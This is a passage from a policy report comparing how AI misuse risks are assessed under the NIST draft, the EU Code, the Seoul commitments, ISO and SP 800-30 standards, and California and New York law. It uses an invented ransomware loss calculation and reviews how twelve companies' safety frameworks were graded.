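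This is a practical compromise, because the reviewers could see the evidence without making it public. But it would take extra time and money. The centres also work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers.

Even at a company that works closely with the government, few people may know what the classified evidence shows. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that most staff at AI labs lack security clearances. The engineers who build a safeguard may therefore not know exactly what it is meant to stop. NNSA avoided much of this problem with the nuclear classifier by giving engineers material they were allowed to read.

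Many critics also think the secrecy favours large companies. According to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that the biggest labs knew the rules while everyone else had to guess, because smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Semafor noted in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that companies without a briefing could face a difficult choice about whether to join.

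The advantage of having read the rules is probably small for now. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced models to fall outside the framework, and open-weight developers are exempt. The advantage matters more to a company catching up with the leaders, which would have to plan its security and release dates around rules that only its competitors had read.

Access to classified expertise may be a more lasting advantage. The five companies with CAISI agreements can learn about their models' weaknesses before release, and Anthropic has a nuclear classifier that most companies couldn't build alone. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, but this would help other large developers more than small ones.

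### What this leaves for biology and chemistry

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold. Bearman recommended that the government also consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities when deciding which models to cover. The framework reportedly refers to national security risks in general, which could include biology, but under the order a model gets the label through the cyber test.

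The gap may be fairly small for the most advanced chatbots, because a general model that excels at hacking will often be strong in biology too. Once such a model is covered, the government might be able to use its 30 days to test both abilities. The gap is much larger for specialised models. There is no reason to expect ESM3, the protein model discussed earlier, to do well on a hacking test.

For biological and chemical risks, developers have to rely on the older channels. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of these risks and works on methods with the departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*. Cleared experts can contribute through TRAINS. But these arrangements have no public equivalent of the "covered" label, so a worrying result in biology doesn't automatically lead to a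 government review.

Developers probably need classified help more with biology than with hacking, because they have so little public evidence about people who attempt biological attacks. The order's focus on hacking is still understandable, since Mythos had made hacking an urgent problem and testers can safely try a cyberattack on an isolated network.

A biological version of NNSA's list could supply some of that help, but it would be harder to write. Vaccine researchers and attackers ask many of the same questions about dangerous pathogens, so a list of suspicious requests would produce more false alarms. It would also need an agency to take charge of it. NNSA is clearly responsible for nuclear weapons, but the government's experts on biological threats are spread across health, defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

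## One misuse scenario under each document

A developer could write up the ransomware scenario under any of the five documents below, but would have to include different parts each time. In the table, "required" means that companies that have signed the document must include the part, and "recommended" means that the document advises including it but a company can decline. "Absent" means that a developer can leave the part out and still follow the document.

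| Part of the threat model | NIST's misuse draft | EU Code | Seoul commitments | ISO/IEC 23894 | SP 800-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Recommended | Required indirectly, through the testing rules | Absent | Absent | Recommended |
| Task chain | Recommended | Required, as part of risk modelling | Absent | Absent | Recommended |
| Model's contribution | Recommended, for each task | Required, through model evaluations | Recommended, as capabilities in general | Absent | Absent |
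| Baseline | Recommended | Absent as a separate estimate | Absent | Absent, apart from existing controls | Absent as a comparison with and without a model |
| Likelihood | Recommended | Required | Absent | Recommended | Recommended |
| Severity | Recommended | Required | Absent, beyond a focus on severe risks | Recommended | Recommended |
| Acceptability | Recommended, by the developer's own tolerance | Required, by the signatory's own criteria | Required, by the company's own thresholds | Recommended, by the organisation's own criteria | Recommended, by the organisation's own tolerance |
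| Updating | Recommended | Required, normally every six months for a signatory's most capable models | Required, as monitoring against the thresholds | Recommended | Recommended |
| Disclosure | Recommended, to the public and other developers | Required, to the AI Office | Required, with exceptions | Recommended, mainly internal | Recommended, mainly internal |

The SP 800-30 column has no "required" entries because NIST leaves the method and format to each organisation. The entries for ISO/IEC 23894 are based on its public summaries and ISO 31000. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) complements such broad guidance with advice for developers of large models, including setting thresholds for unacceptable risk.

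The Seoul column has the most gaps. Signatories promised to assess risks, but the commitments don't mention who might attack or how. The UK government's press release comes closest to identifying an actor, giving misuse "by bad actors" as an example of what company frameworks would examine.

### The calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each attempt five ransomware attacks a year. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs €2 million, so the groups cause losses of €100 million a year.

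A developer then releases a model. Forty of the groups use it, and their success rate rises to 14%. Because the model makes attacks easier, 20 new groups start using it to attack firms.

| Groups | Number | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successful attacks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing groups that don't use the model | 60 | 300 | 10% | 30 | €60 million |
| Existing groups that use it | 40 | 200 | 14% | 28 | €56 million |
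| New groups that use it | 20 | 100 | 14% | 14 | €28 million |
| Total with the model | 120 | 600 | 12% | 72 | €144 million |

The 40 existing users would have caused €40 million of losses anyway, so the model adds only €16 million through them. The new groups would not have attacked anyone without it, so their whole €28 million counts. The added loss is

(40 × 5 × (0.14 − 0.10) + 20 × 5 × 0.14) × €2 million = €44 million a year.

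The developer can estimate the rise from 10% to 14% by testing the model. It can't get the figure of 20 new groups this way, because a test measures how people perform once they try, not how many more people would try. The next table shows how the added loss depends on both the rise and the number of new groups.

| Success rate with the model | No new groups | 20 new groups | 40 new groups |
|---|---|---|---|
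| 12% | €8 million | €32 million | €56 million |
| 14% | €16 million | €44 million | €72 million |
| 16% | €24 million | €56 million | €88 million |

If the developer halves its estimate of the uplift, from four percentage points to two, the added loss falls from €44 million to €32 million. If it instead leaves out the new groups, the added loss falls to €16 million. In this example, the choice of actors affects the result more than the measured uplift does. Without the new groups, the existing users' success rate would have to reach 21% for the model to add €44 million in losses.

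This result depends on the new groups being fairly competent. They are probably less skilled than the existing ones, and if they succeeded less than 8% of the time, they would add less harm than the existing users do. Some of them may also have switched to ransomware from another crime, such as card fraud. The net harm to society would then be smaller than €44 million, although the ransomware victims would lose just as much.

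The example also fixes attempts at five per user per year. If the model let the 40 existing users make six each, they would add about €27 million instead of €16 million.

### Whether actors matter this much in practice

The best available evidence is SaferAI's study of nine kinds of cyberattack, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). It uses the same four quantities as the example: actors, attempts, success rate and damage. The study found that none of the four consistently drove the added risk. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor, and the other three varied in importance by kind of attack. A developer therefore can't assume that new groups will always matter more than uplift.

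For ransomware, the study gives some support to the example. The estimated number of groups attacking small firms rose as models became more capable, but the number attacking large firms hardly changed. A developer might reasonably expect new groups to attack small firms first.

The number of actors is also among the hardest inputs to estimate. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the study's nine cybersecurity experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors and the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues pointed out that part of this difference may be mathematical, since a probability can't exceed one but a count has no upper limit.

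The researchers saw a similar pattern when they had a language model play the part of experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, while its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. For eight of the nine kinds of attack, the study used only the model's estimates, so it may understate the effect of new attackers. The researchers advised against basing decisions on their exact figures.

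Expert review may catch bad probabilities more easily than bad counts, such as the number of actors. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. The test involved only one reviewer and didn't include the number of actors.

The same paper recommends estimating the number of actors separately from the number of attempts each one makes. A developer that estimates only "attacks per year" could miss that new attackers have appeared or that existing ones are working faster.

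### Which documents point to the new groups

In NIST's draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to consider "the number of malicious actors that may exist" when they assess each threat profile. It also suggested considering whether a planned release would change how many actors have access to the model. It added in the cyber appendix that a model can let more people carry out a type of attack.

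A developer that followed all this advice would probably ask about new groups, but a hurried one could take the number of actors to mean the 100 groups the police already know about. The draft has no separate step for estimating how many people a model would attract, and developers don't have to follow its advice.

A duty in the EU Code could lead signatories to the same question. In the text Zacherl reproduces, the definition of cyber offence includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A signatory that models ransomware under this heading would find it hard to leave out the people those barriers used to stop, though it doesn't have to count them.

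However, the signatory might never model ransomware. The Code defines cyber offence as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and the signatory could argue that a €2 million attack on a mid-sized firm is neither. It could then develop a scenario about a power grid instead and treat that as sufficient. But the definition also mentions "attack scaling", which supports including ransomware, because 72 successful attacks a year are a large-scale problem even if each one is ordinary. The AI Office would have to decide which reading is right.

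The other three documents are unlikely to lead a developer to the new groups:

- **Seoul commitments.** Companies assess "foreseeable" misuse. New groups are foreseeable if someone looks for them, but no commitment makes a company look.
- **ISO/IEC 23894.** A company identifies sources of risk, which could include future criminals. It could also stop at the groups that already attack its customers or its own systems.
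- **SP 800-30.** An organisation chooses which types of adversary to consider. It may also limit itself to events that it or its peers have already observed, and nobody has observed an attack by a group that has not yet formed.

### Which baseline to subtract

The €44 million is the difference from a world without the model, but what that world contains differs between the documents. NIST's draft includes the AI models that criminals already have. The SaferAI study uses a baseline in which AI gives attackers negligible help, based mostly on data from before criminals used AI widely.

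Suppose older models had already raised the 40 groups' success rate to 12% and attracted ten of the new groups, which also succeeded 12% of the time. Losses would have been €120 million before the release, so the new model would add €24 million. Both figures are for the same model and the same 72 attacks.

NIST's approach would give €24 million. An EU signatory could report either figure, because the Code has no rule on baselines. If one company reported €24 million and another reported €44 million, the AI Office could wrongly conclude that the second company's model was more dangerous. Companies could prevent this by reporting the total with the model, €144 million, alongside the baseline they used.

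### Numbers and words

None of the five documents requires a numerical estimate. The EU Code and SP 800-30 both accept a rating of "moderate", which the single ransomware group received under SP 800-30 both with and without the model. NIST's draft and ISO/IEC 23894 also allow estimates in words.

Under the Seoul commitments, "moderate risk" would not work as a threshold unless the company defined it, because companies must be able to tell when a model has crossed a threshold. But a company can meet that condition by measuring the model's capabilities, without estimating losses.

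The main advantage of a numerical prediction is that it can be proved wrong. A developer that predicts 72 successful attacks can compare that figure with the number that occur over the next year. Murray and colleagues observed in their paper on method that predictions using words such as "significantly" are much harder to disprove.

A useful check also depends on the new groups. Without the model, the number of successes would still vary by chance, typically by about seven in either direction from the expected 50. If only the existing groups used the model, the expected number would be 58. Chance alone would produce at least that many in about one year in eight, but would almost never produce 72.

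Real data would be messier. Victims often hide attacks, and according to the cyber study, ransom payments can change sharply from year to year. Criminals also change their methods. The Cl0p group, once known for both locking and stealing data, now increasingly just steals it. A developer might see attacks fall for reasons unrelated to its model and wrongly conclude that its estimate was too high.

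### From the estimate to the release decision

Suppose the developer will accept no more than €25 million of added losses a year. It would release the model if it left the new groups out of its estimate (€16 million) or counted older AI models in the baseline (€24 million). It would hold the model back if it included the new groups and compared the result with a world without AI (€44 million). The Seoul commitments let the company set the threshold and don't mention a baseline, so the developer could make any of these choices.

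Many companies would not make this comparison. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the safety policies that companies adopted after Seoul as nested "if-then" commitments triggered by capability thresholds. The model has the same capabilities whether it attracts 20 new groups or none, so a capability threshold gives the same result at €16 million and €44 million.

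The figure of 20 new groups is a guess, which supports GovAI's case for relying on capability thresholds instead of risk estimates. But a company can't work out from a capability threshold how strong its safeguards need to be. As Murray and colleagues argued in the cyber study, a company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce that risk.

The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring a signatory's Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out the model's full capabilities. Suppose safeguards cut the success rate of groups using the model from 14% to 11% and keep out ten of the 20 new groups. The added loss then falls from €44 million to €15 million. If the signatory had omitted the new groups from its estimate, it would have reported a fall from €16 million to €4 million.

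Leaving out the new groups therefore hides most of the safeguards' benefit as well as most of the risk. A company might then spend too little on measures such as identity checks, which may do little against an established gang with stolen documents but may deter people who are only considering a first attack.

### After the release

The Code has the most demanding rules on updates. A signatory lists the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and must update its report if one of them occurs. For the ransomware case, it could write that its reasoning fails if investigators find more than ten new groups using the model. This would give the company and the AI Office a way to monitor an uncertain assumption. The Code doesn't require the condition to be that specific, so a signatory could instead write "a material change in criminal activity".

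NIST's draft is the only one of the five that explicitly advises comparing old predictions with results. Seoul signatories monitor how close a model is to their thresholds. With a capability threshold, they could do this faithfully for a year without noticing any new groups, because the model would not have changed. Under SP 800-30, an organisation decides how long an assessment remains valid and what would make it out of date.

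The documents also differ on who learns of the €44 million estimate. An EU signatory must report it to the AI Office and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, though small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. SP 800-30 and ISO/IEC 23894 mostly cover communication within an organisation and with those it chooses to consult, so the owners of the 72 firms might never hear of the estimate.

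### Common ground and the main differences

Under all five documents, an organisation identifies what could go wrong, assesses it, compares the result with a limit and repeats the process when things change. It chooses the method and sets the limit itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, found that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the Seoul commitments call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined.

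This freedom lets a developer use one threat model for several purposes. Seoul signatories have promised to take account of emerging best practice and international standards, and the EU Code accepts any method that is appropriate and state of the art. NIST's draft suggests aligning public reports with the Seoul and G7 commitments.

For the ransomware estimate, the most important difference between the documents is whether they direct the developer to consider the number of attackers and the baseline. Only NIST's draft clearly covers both. In the invented example, those two choices moved the estimate between €16 million and €44 million, more than any plausible error in the uplift test would.

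The documents also differ in what happens after a bad result. EU and Seoul signatories have both promised to stop if the risk is unacceptable, but only the EU has a regulator to enforce that promise. Developers who follow NIST's draft don't have to make such a promise.

The strongest questions and the strongest obligations are therefore in different documents. An EU signatory can combine them by using NIST's threat profiles as its risk scenarios and adding an estimate of how many new attackers the model would attract. The AI Office could then see and challenge the assumption of 20 new groups.

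## Vague terms and what developers do with them

The estimates in the ransomware example ranged from €16 million to €44 million because the developer could choose which attackers to count and what to compare its model with. Much of that freedom comes from a few terms that the documents leave undefined or define loosely. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and found that the rules on risk assessment prescribe a detailed structure but give too little guidance on how to carry out the assessment.

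### Seven terms and their readings

A company acting in good faith could adopt either reading in each row.

| Phrase | Lenient reading | Strict reading | Effect on the threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other software that may use the model, "as reasonably foreseeable" (EU Code) | Products that the company or its known customers are building | Anything a capable user could connect to the model, including hacking tools | The ransomware group either gets advice from a chatbot or runs agents inside the victim's network. |
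| A "state-of-the-art" framework (EU Code) | The most advanced method that any provider uses now | The most advanced method in published research | A scenario is either a written list of steps or a numerical model with expert estimates. |
| "Adequate coverage" (NIST's draft, on the list of threat profiles) | One profile for each kind of harm the draft mentions | A profile for every actor and route that outside experts consider plausible | Biology gets either one profile of a novice or several, including a trained scientist. |
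| "Proportionate to the risks" (NIST's draft) | In proportion to the risk the developer expects | In proportion to the worst risk it hasn't ruled out | A model that the developer expects to be weak at chemistry gets either a brief profile or a full one. |
| Protect the model "if necessary" (NIST's draft) | Once tests show that it is dangerous | From the start, unless the developer can show that it is harmless | Thieves enter the threat model either late in development or before training. |
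| "Acceptable" risk (EU Code) | Little more than the risk from models already available | Below a fixed level, whatever competitors do | The developer estimates either its own addition to the harm or the total. |
| "Severe" risks (Seoul commitments) | Thousands of deaths | Dozens of deaths | The scenarios either stop at pandemics and similar disasters or include a gas attack on a train. |

The EU Code leaves less room for lenient readings than its wording suggests. In the recitals that Zacherl reproduces, signatories agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. They recognise a precautionary principle for risks that lack good scientific data. They also accept that they will often need state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. NIST's draft has no equivalent, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute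 let developers meet its objectives in whatever way "they deem appropriate".

"Proportionate" is circular in the same way as NIST's exemption from detailed chemical and biological profiles. A developer that expects little risk will do a light assessment, and so is less likely to find anything that would change its mind.

Defining a term doesn't always settle its meaning. The Code's glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice, but Kyrychenko and colleagues describe the term as covering both "current best practices" and "cutting-edge achievements". METR built its template framework mainly from the Code, yet said it did not believe the template was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied the template and claimed to meet both standards would be reading them more leniently than METR does.

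### Four decisions left to the developer

These terms leave developers to decide which actors to include, when the list of scenarios is complete, how to estimate likelihood, and how much risk to accept.

The decisions depend on different kinds of knowledge. Choosing which actors to consider requires an understanding of crime, terrorism and espionage. To judge whether a list is complete, a developer has to search for omissions, but no search can prove there are none. An estimate of likelihood can be right or wrong, so better data and methods should improve it. Deciding how much risk to accept is a judgement about other people's safety, which no experiment can settle.

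Each decision also affects the others. Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance per year that its model leads to an attack causing over $500 million in damage. It has written three independent scenarios and estimates a 0.4% chance for each. The chance of at least one such attack is

1 − 0.996³ ≈ 1.2%,

which is over the limit. If the company had stopped after two scenarios, the total would have been 0.8%, and it could have released the model. If its experts had estimated 0.3% for each scenario, all three together would have come to 0.9%. And if it had compared each scenario with the limit separately, it could have added any number of them without exceeding it.

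The company could use any of these versions without making a false statement. An outsider who learned only that the risk was "within our tolerance" could not tell which version the company had used.

### How twelve companies used this freedom

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. The team, from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published under the Seoul commitments, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed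 all the scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% |
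| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 16% | 17% |

A company that copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54% overall.

Few frameworks contain much about actors. Meta (41%) and xAI (31%) scored highest on risk modelling, and the rest scored 4% to 29%. In one of Meta's scenarios, a model automates an entire attack on a well-protected company network, for ransom or to steal trade secrets, at much less than the black-market price. The scenario includes the steps, the purpose and a baseline, but doesn't specify the attacker. xAI listed five steps in using AI to design a biological or chemical weapon, and Stelling and colleagues considered this list the leading published practice. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring outside changes, such as attackers becoming more capable.

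Nine of the companies monitored two to four kinds of risk, and most gave no reasons for leaving others out. None scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. Cohere did explain one of its exclusions. It left out radiological and nuclear risks because it considered studies of their likelihood too limited in method and transparency. Under the EU Code's precautionary principle, weak evidence would be a reason for more care.

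No company published a probability or severity score for any of its risk models. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and Nvidia defined risk as likelihood times severity times "observability", but neither applied its scale to a scenario.

The companies differed widely on how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI defined it as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. Google DeepMind referred to "severe harm" without defining it. If terrorists hacked a power grid, killing 300 people and causing $5 billion in damage, the attack would exceed xAI's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's. None of the companies stated what probability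 of such harm it would accept.

Some companies gave themselves more freedom when they revised their frameworks. xAI's draft of February 2025 used "would" for many commitments, while the final version of August 2025 used "may". xAI also removed the draft's capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had already exceeded those for hacking tests. Google DeepMind replaced two hacking thresholds that had numerical benchmarks with a single general definition. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether such changes reflected lessons learned or weaker safety, because the companies had not explained them.

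### How far to trust the scores

The researchers graded only public frameworks and took them at face value, so a company could score badly despite strong private practices or score well despite breaking its promises. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a report on the model.

The researchers also scored firm commitments higher than discretionary ones. The results therefore partly reflect their view that frameworks should hold companies to account, and a reader who sees frameworks as tools for internal learning might score them differently. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. However, the researchers published their evidence and reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

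Rankings also depend on what the grader assesses. Meta and Google DeepMind scored almost the same in this study, but the website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it considered more than the frameworks.

Some of the scores are now out of date. Anthropic's grade, for example, is for its May 2025 framework, which it replaced in February 2026. The new version no longer commits Anthropic to pausing development unilaterally, a change the company explained at length in public.

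The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is a more recent but much broader comparison. Anthropic again had the highest overall grade, while OpenAI led on risk assessment because of its wider range of tests and its work with outside testers. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, and Mistral ranked last. The index can't show whether Mistral's misuse scenarios are poor, because the company may have given them only to the AI Office.

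### The case for leaving the choices open

The main argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows the best way to assess these risks, so a regulator that prescribed a method now might force every company to use a bad one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute called the existing approaches "still nascent". Anthropic (2026), in its proposals for AI legislation, called the discipline of evaluating and governing advanced AI young. Anthropic has an interest in flexible rules, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) expressed a similar concern about OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. It found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that "do not yet exist".

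The grading study partly supports this. A company that copied all the best provisions would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. Stelling and colleagues suggested that good governance practices exist but few companies adopt them, whereas good risk analysis methods may not exist yet.

Another reason for flexibility is that hosted chatbots, open-weight models and protein models need different lists of actors and allow different safeguards. The EU Code accommodates these differences by accepting alternative methods that are more efficient and at least as safe.

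Detailed scenarios can also help attackers, which is a good reason to keep them out of public documents. But that risk does little to justify letting companies choose which scenarios to write, because a regulator could require a scenario about a trained scientist and read it confidentially.

The argument from immature science is strongest for likelihood. It is weaker for the choice of actors, because a developer can include a scientist or an insider without a precise model of either. It hardly applies to how much risk is acceptable, since with better measurement people would know how large a risk is but would still have to decide whether to accept it.

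### The case against

Companies that write their own rules also judge whether they have followed them, and they earn money from releasing their models. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked Senate leaders to let the government, rather than AI companies, set binding safety standards. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises.

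In the grading study's examples, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Google DeepMind made its thresholds less specific, and OpenAI removed an earlier plan for staff to look for new categories of risk. Each company may have had good reasons, but no outside rule required it to show that the new version was as safe as the old one.

Discretion also makes results hard to compare, because two companies can call a risk "acceptable" after considering different attackers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British members of parliament, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, the first of which is "Define the harms and acceptable risks".

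Competition can spread lenient readings of vague terms. Anthropic's 2025 framework let the company consider weaker safeguards if a competitor had released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, though the company promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had clauses that allowed comparisons with competitors. If every company could release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one available, the permitted risk would more than double after eight such releases.

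The Frontier Model Forum has pointed out that a company with a fixed limit faces the opposite problem. The company may lose customers to a less careful competitor that releases an equally dangerous model anyway. A common limit set by law would address both problems, at least among the companies it covers.

Giving the decision to a government doesn't necessarily make the rules clearer. In another proposal, ARI (2026) complained that the Trump administration was regularly blocking releases on "unspecified criteria". The NSA's cyber threshold is also classified.

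### Harm thresholds in state law

California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain other crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

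For these incidents, the law defines what counts as catastrophic. A large developer can't leave out a chemical attack on the grounds that it would injure only 200 people. The law also partly defines the baseline, because it excludes information already available in substantially similar form from a source other than a general AI model. A developer therefore can't dismiss a risk just because an older chatbot gives the same answer.

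The threshold doesn't settle likelihood, as three invented attacks show.

| Attack | People killed or seriously injured | Chance per year | Expected casualties per year | Above California's harm threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen released in a city | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 | Yes |
| Nerve agent in a railway station | 60 | 5% | 3 | Yes |
| Nerve agent in an office | 40 | 50% | 20 | No |

The attack with the most expected casualties is the only one below the threshold. The city attack is above it, but the number makes only one term precise. The result still depends on the meaning of "material", and a developer could argue that a risk of one in 10,000 does not qualify.

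The ransomware example falls outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophe. The law counts damage from a single incident, so the 72 attacks, at about €2 million each, can't be added together to qualify. The criminals also direct the attacks themselves, and SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That threshold would have excluded the attack on the railway station, which would have counted in California. The bill also banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm, but it did not define "unreasonable." Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

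SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework but lets them choose the actors, methods and capability thresholds in it. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. For example, a company could say it "may consider" testing its safeguards against skilled criminals, which it could hardly violate, instead of promising to run those tests every six months.

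### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 proposal, would take more of these decisions away from companies. NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the leading companies would have full access to the companies' models and check whether the safeguards matched the risk.

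This would largely settle how much protection a model at a given level needs. Two companies with models at the same level would have to meet the same requirements, and neither could lower them because a competitor had. Examiners could also read scenarios too dangerous to publish.

Deciding which level a model belongs to would be harder. The proposal's examples are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Officials can measure how much radioactive material a facility holds, and scientists can study how a pathogen spreads. A model's danger depends much more on who uses it and what else they have. If a level covered models that give "significant help" with a biological weapon, the agencies would still have to decide whether that meant help for a novice or for a scientist, and what to compare that help with.

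Six months is also very short compared with the time European standards bodies have spent on their AI standards. The agencies could meet the deadline with broad descriptions, but these would return much of the discretion to companies or pass it to the examiners.

Regulators could specify some parts of a threat model before the science matures. They could publish a minimum list of actors for each kind of harm, choose a common baseline, and require companies to explain in writing why they left out any actor or scenario. Companies could keep their own methods for estimating likelihood until better ones exist, and outsiders could at least check whether those estimates covered the same attackers.
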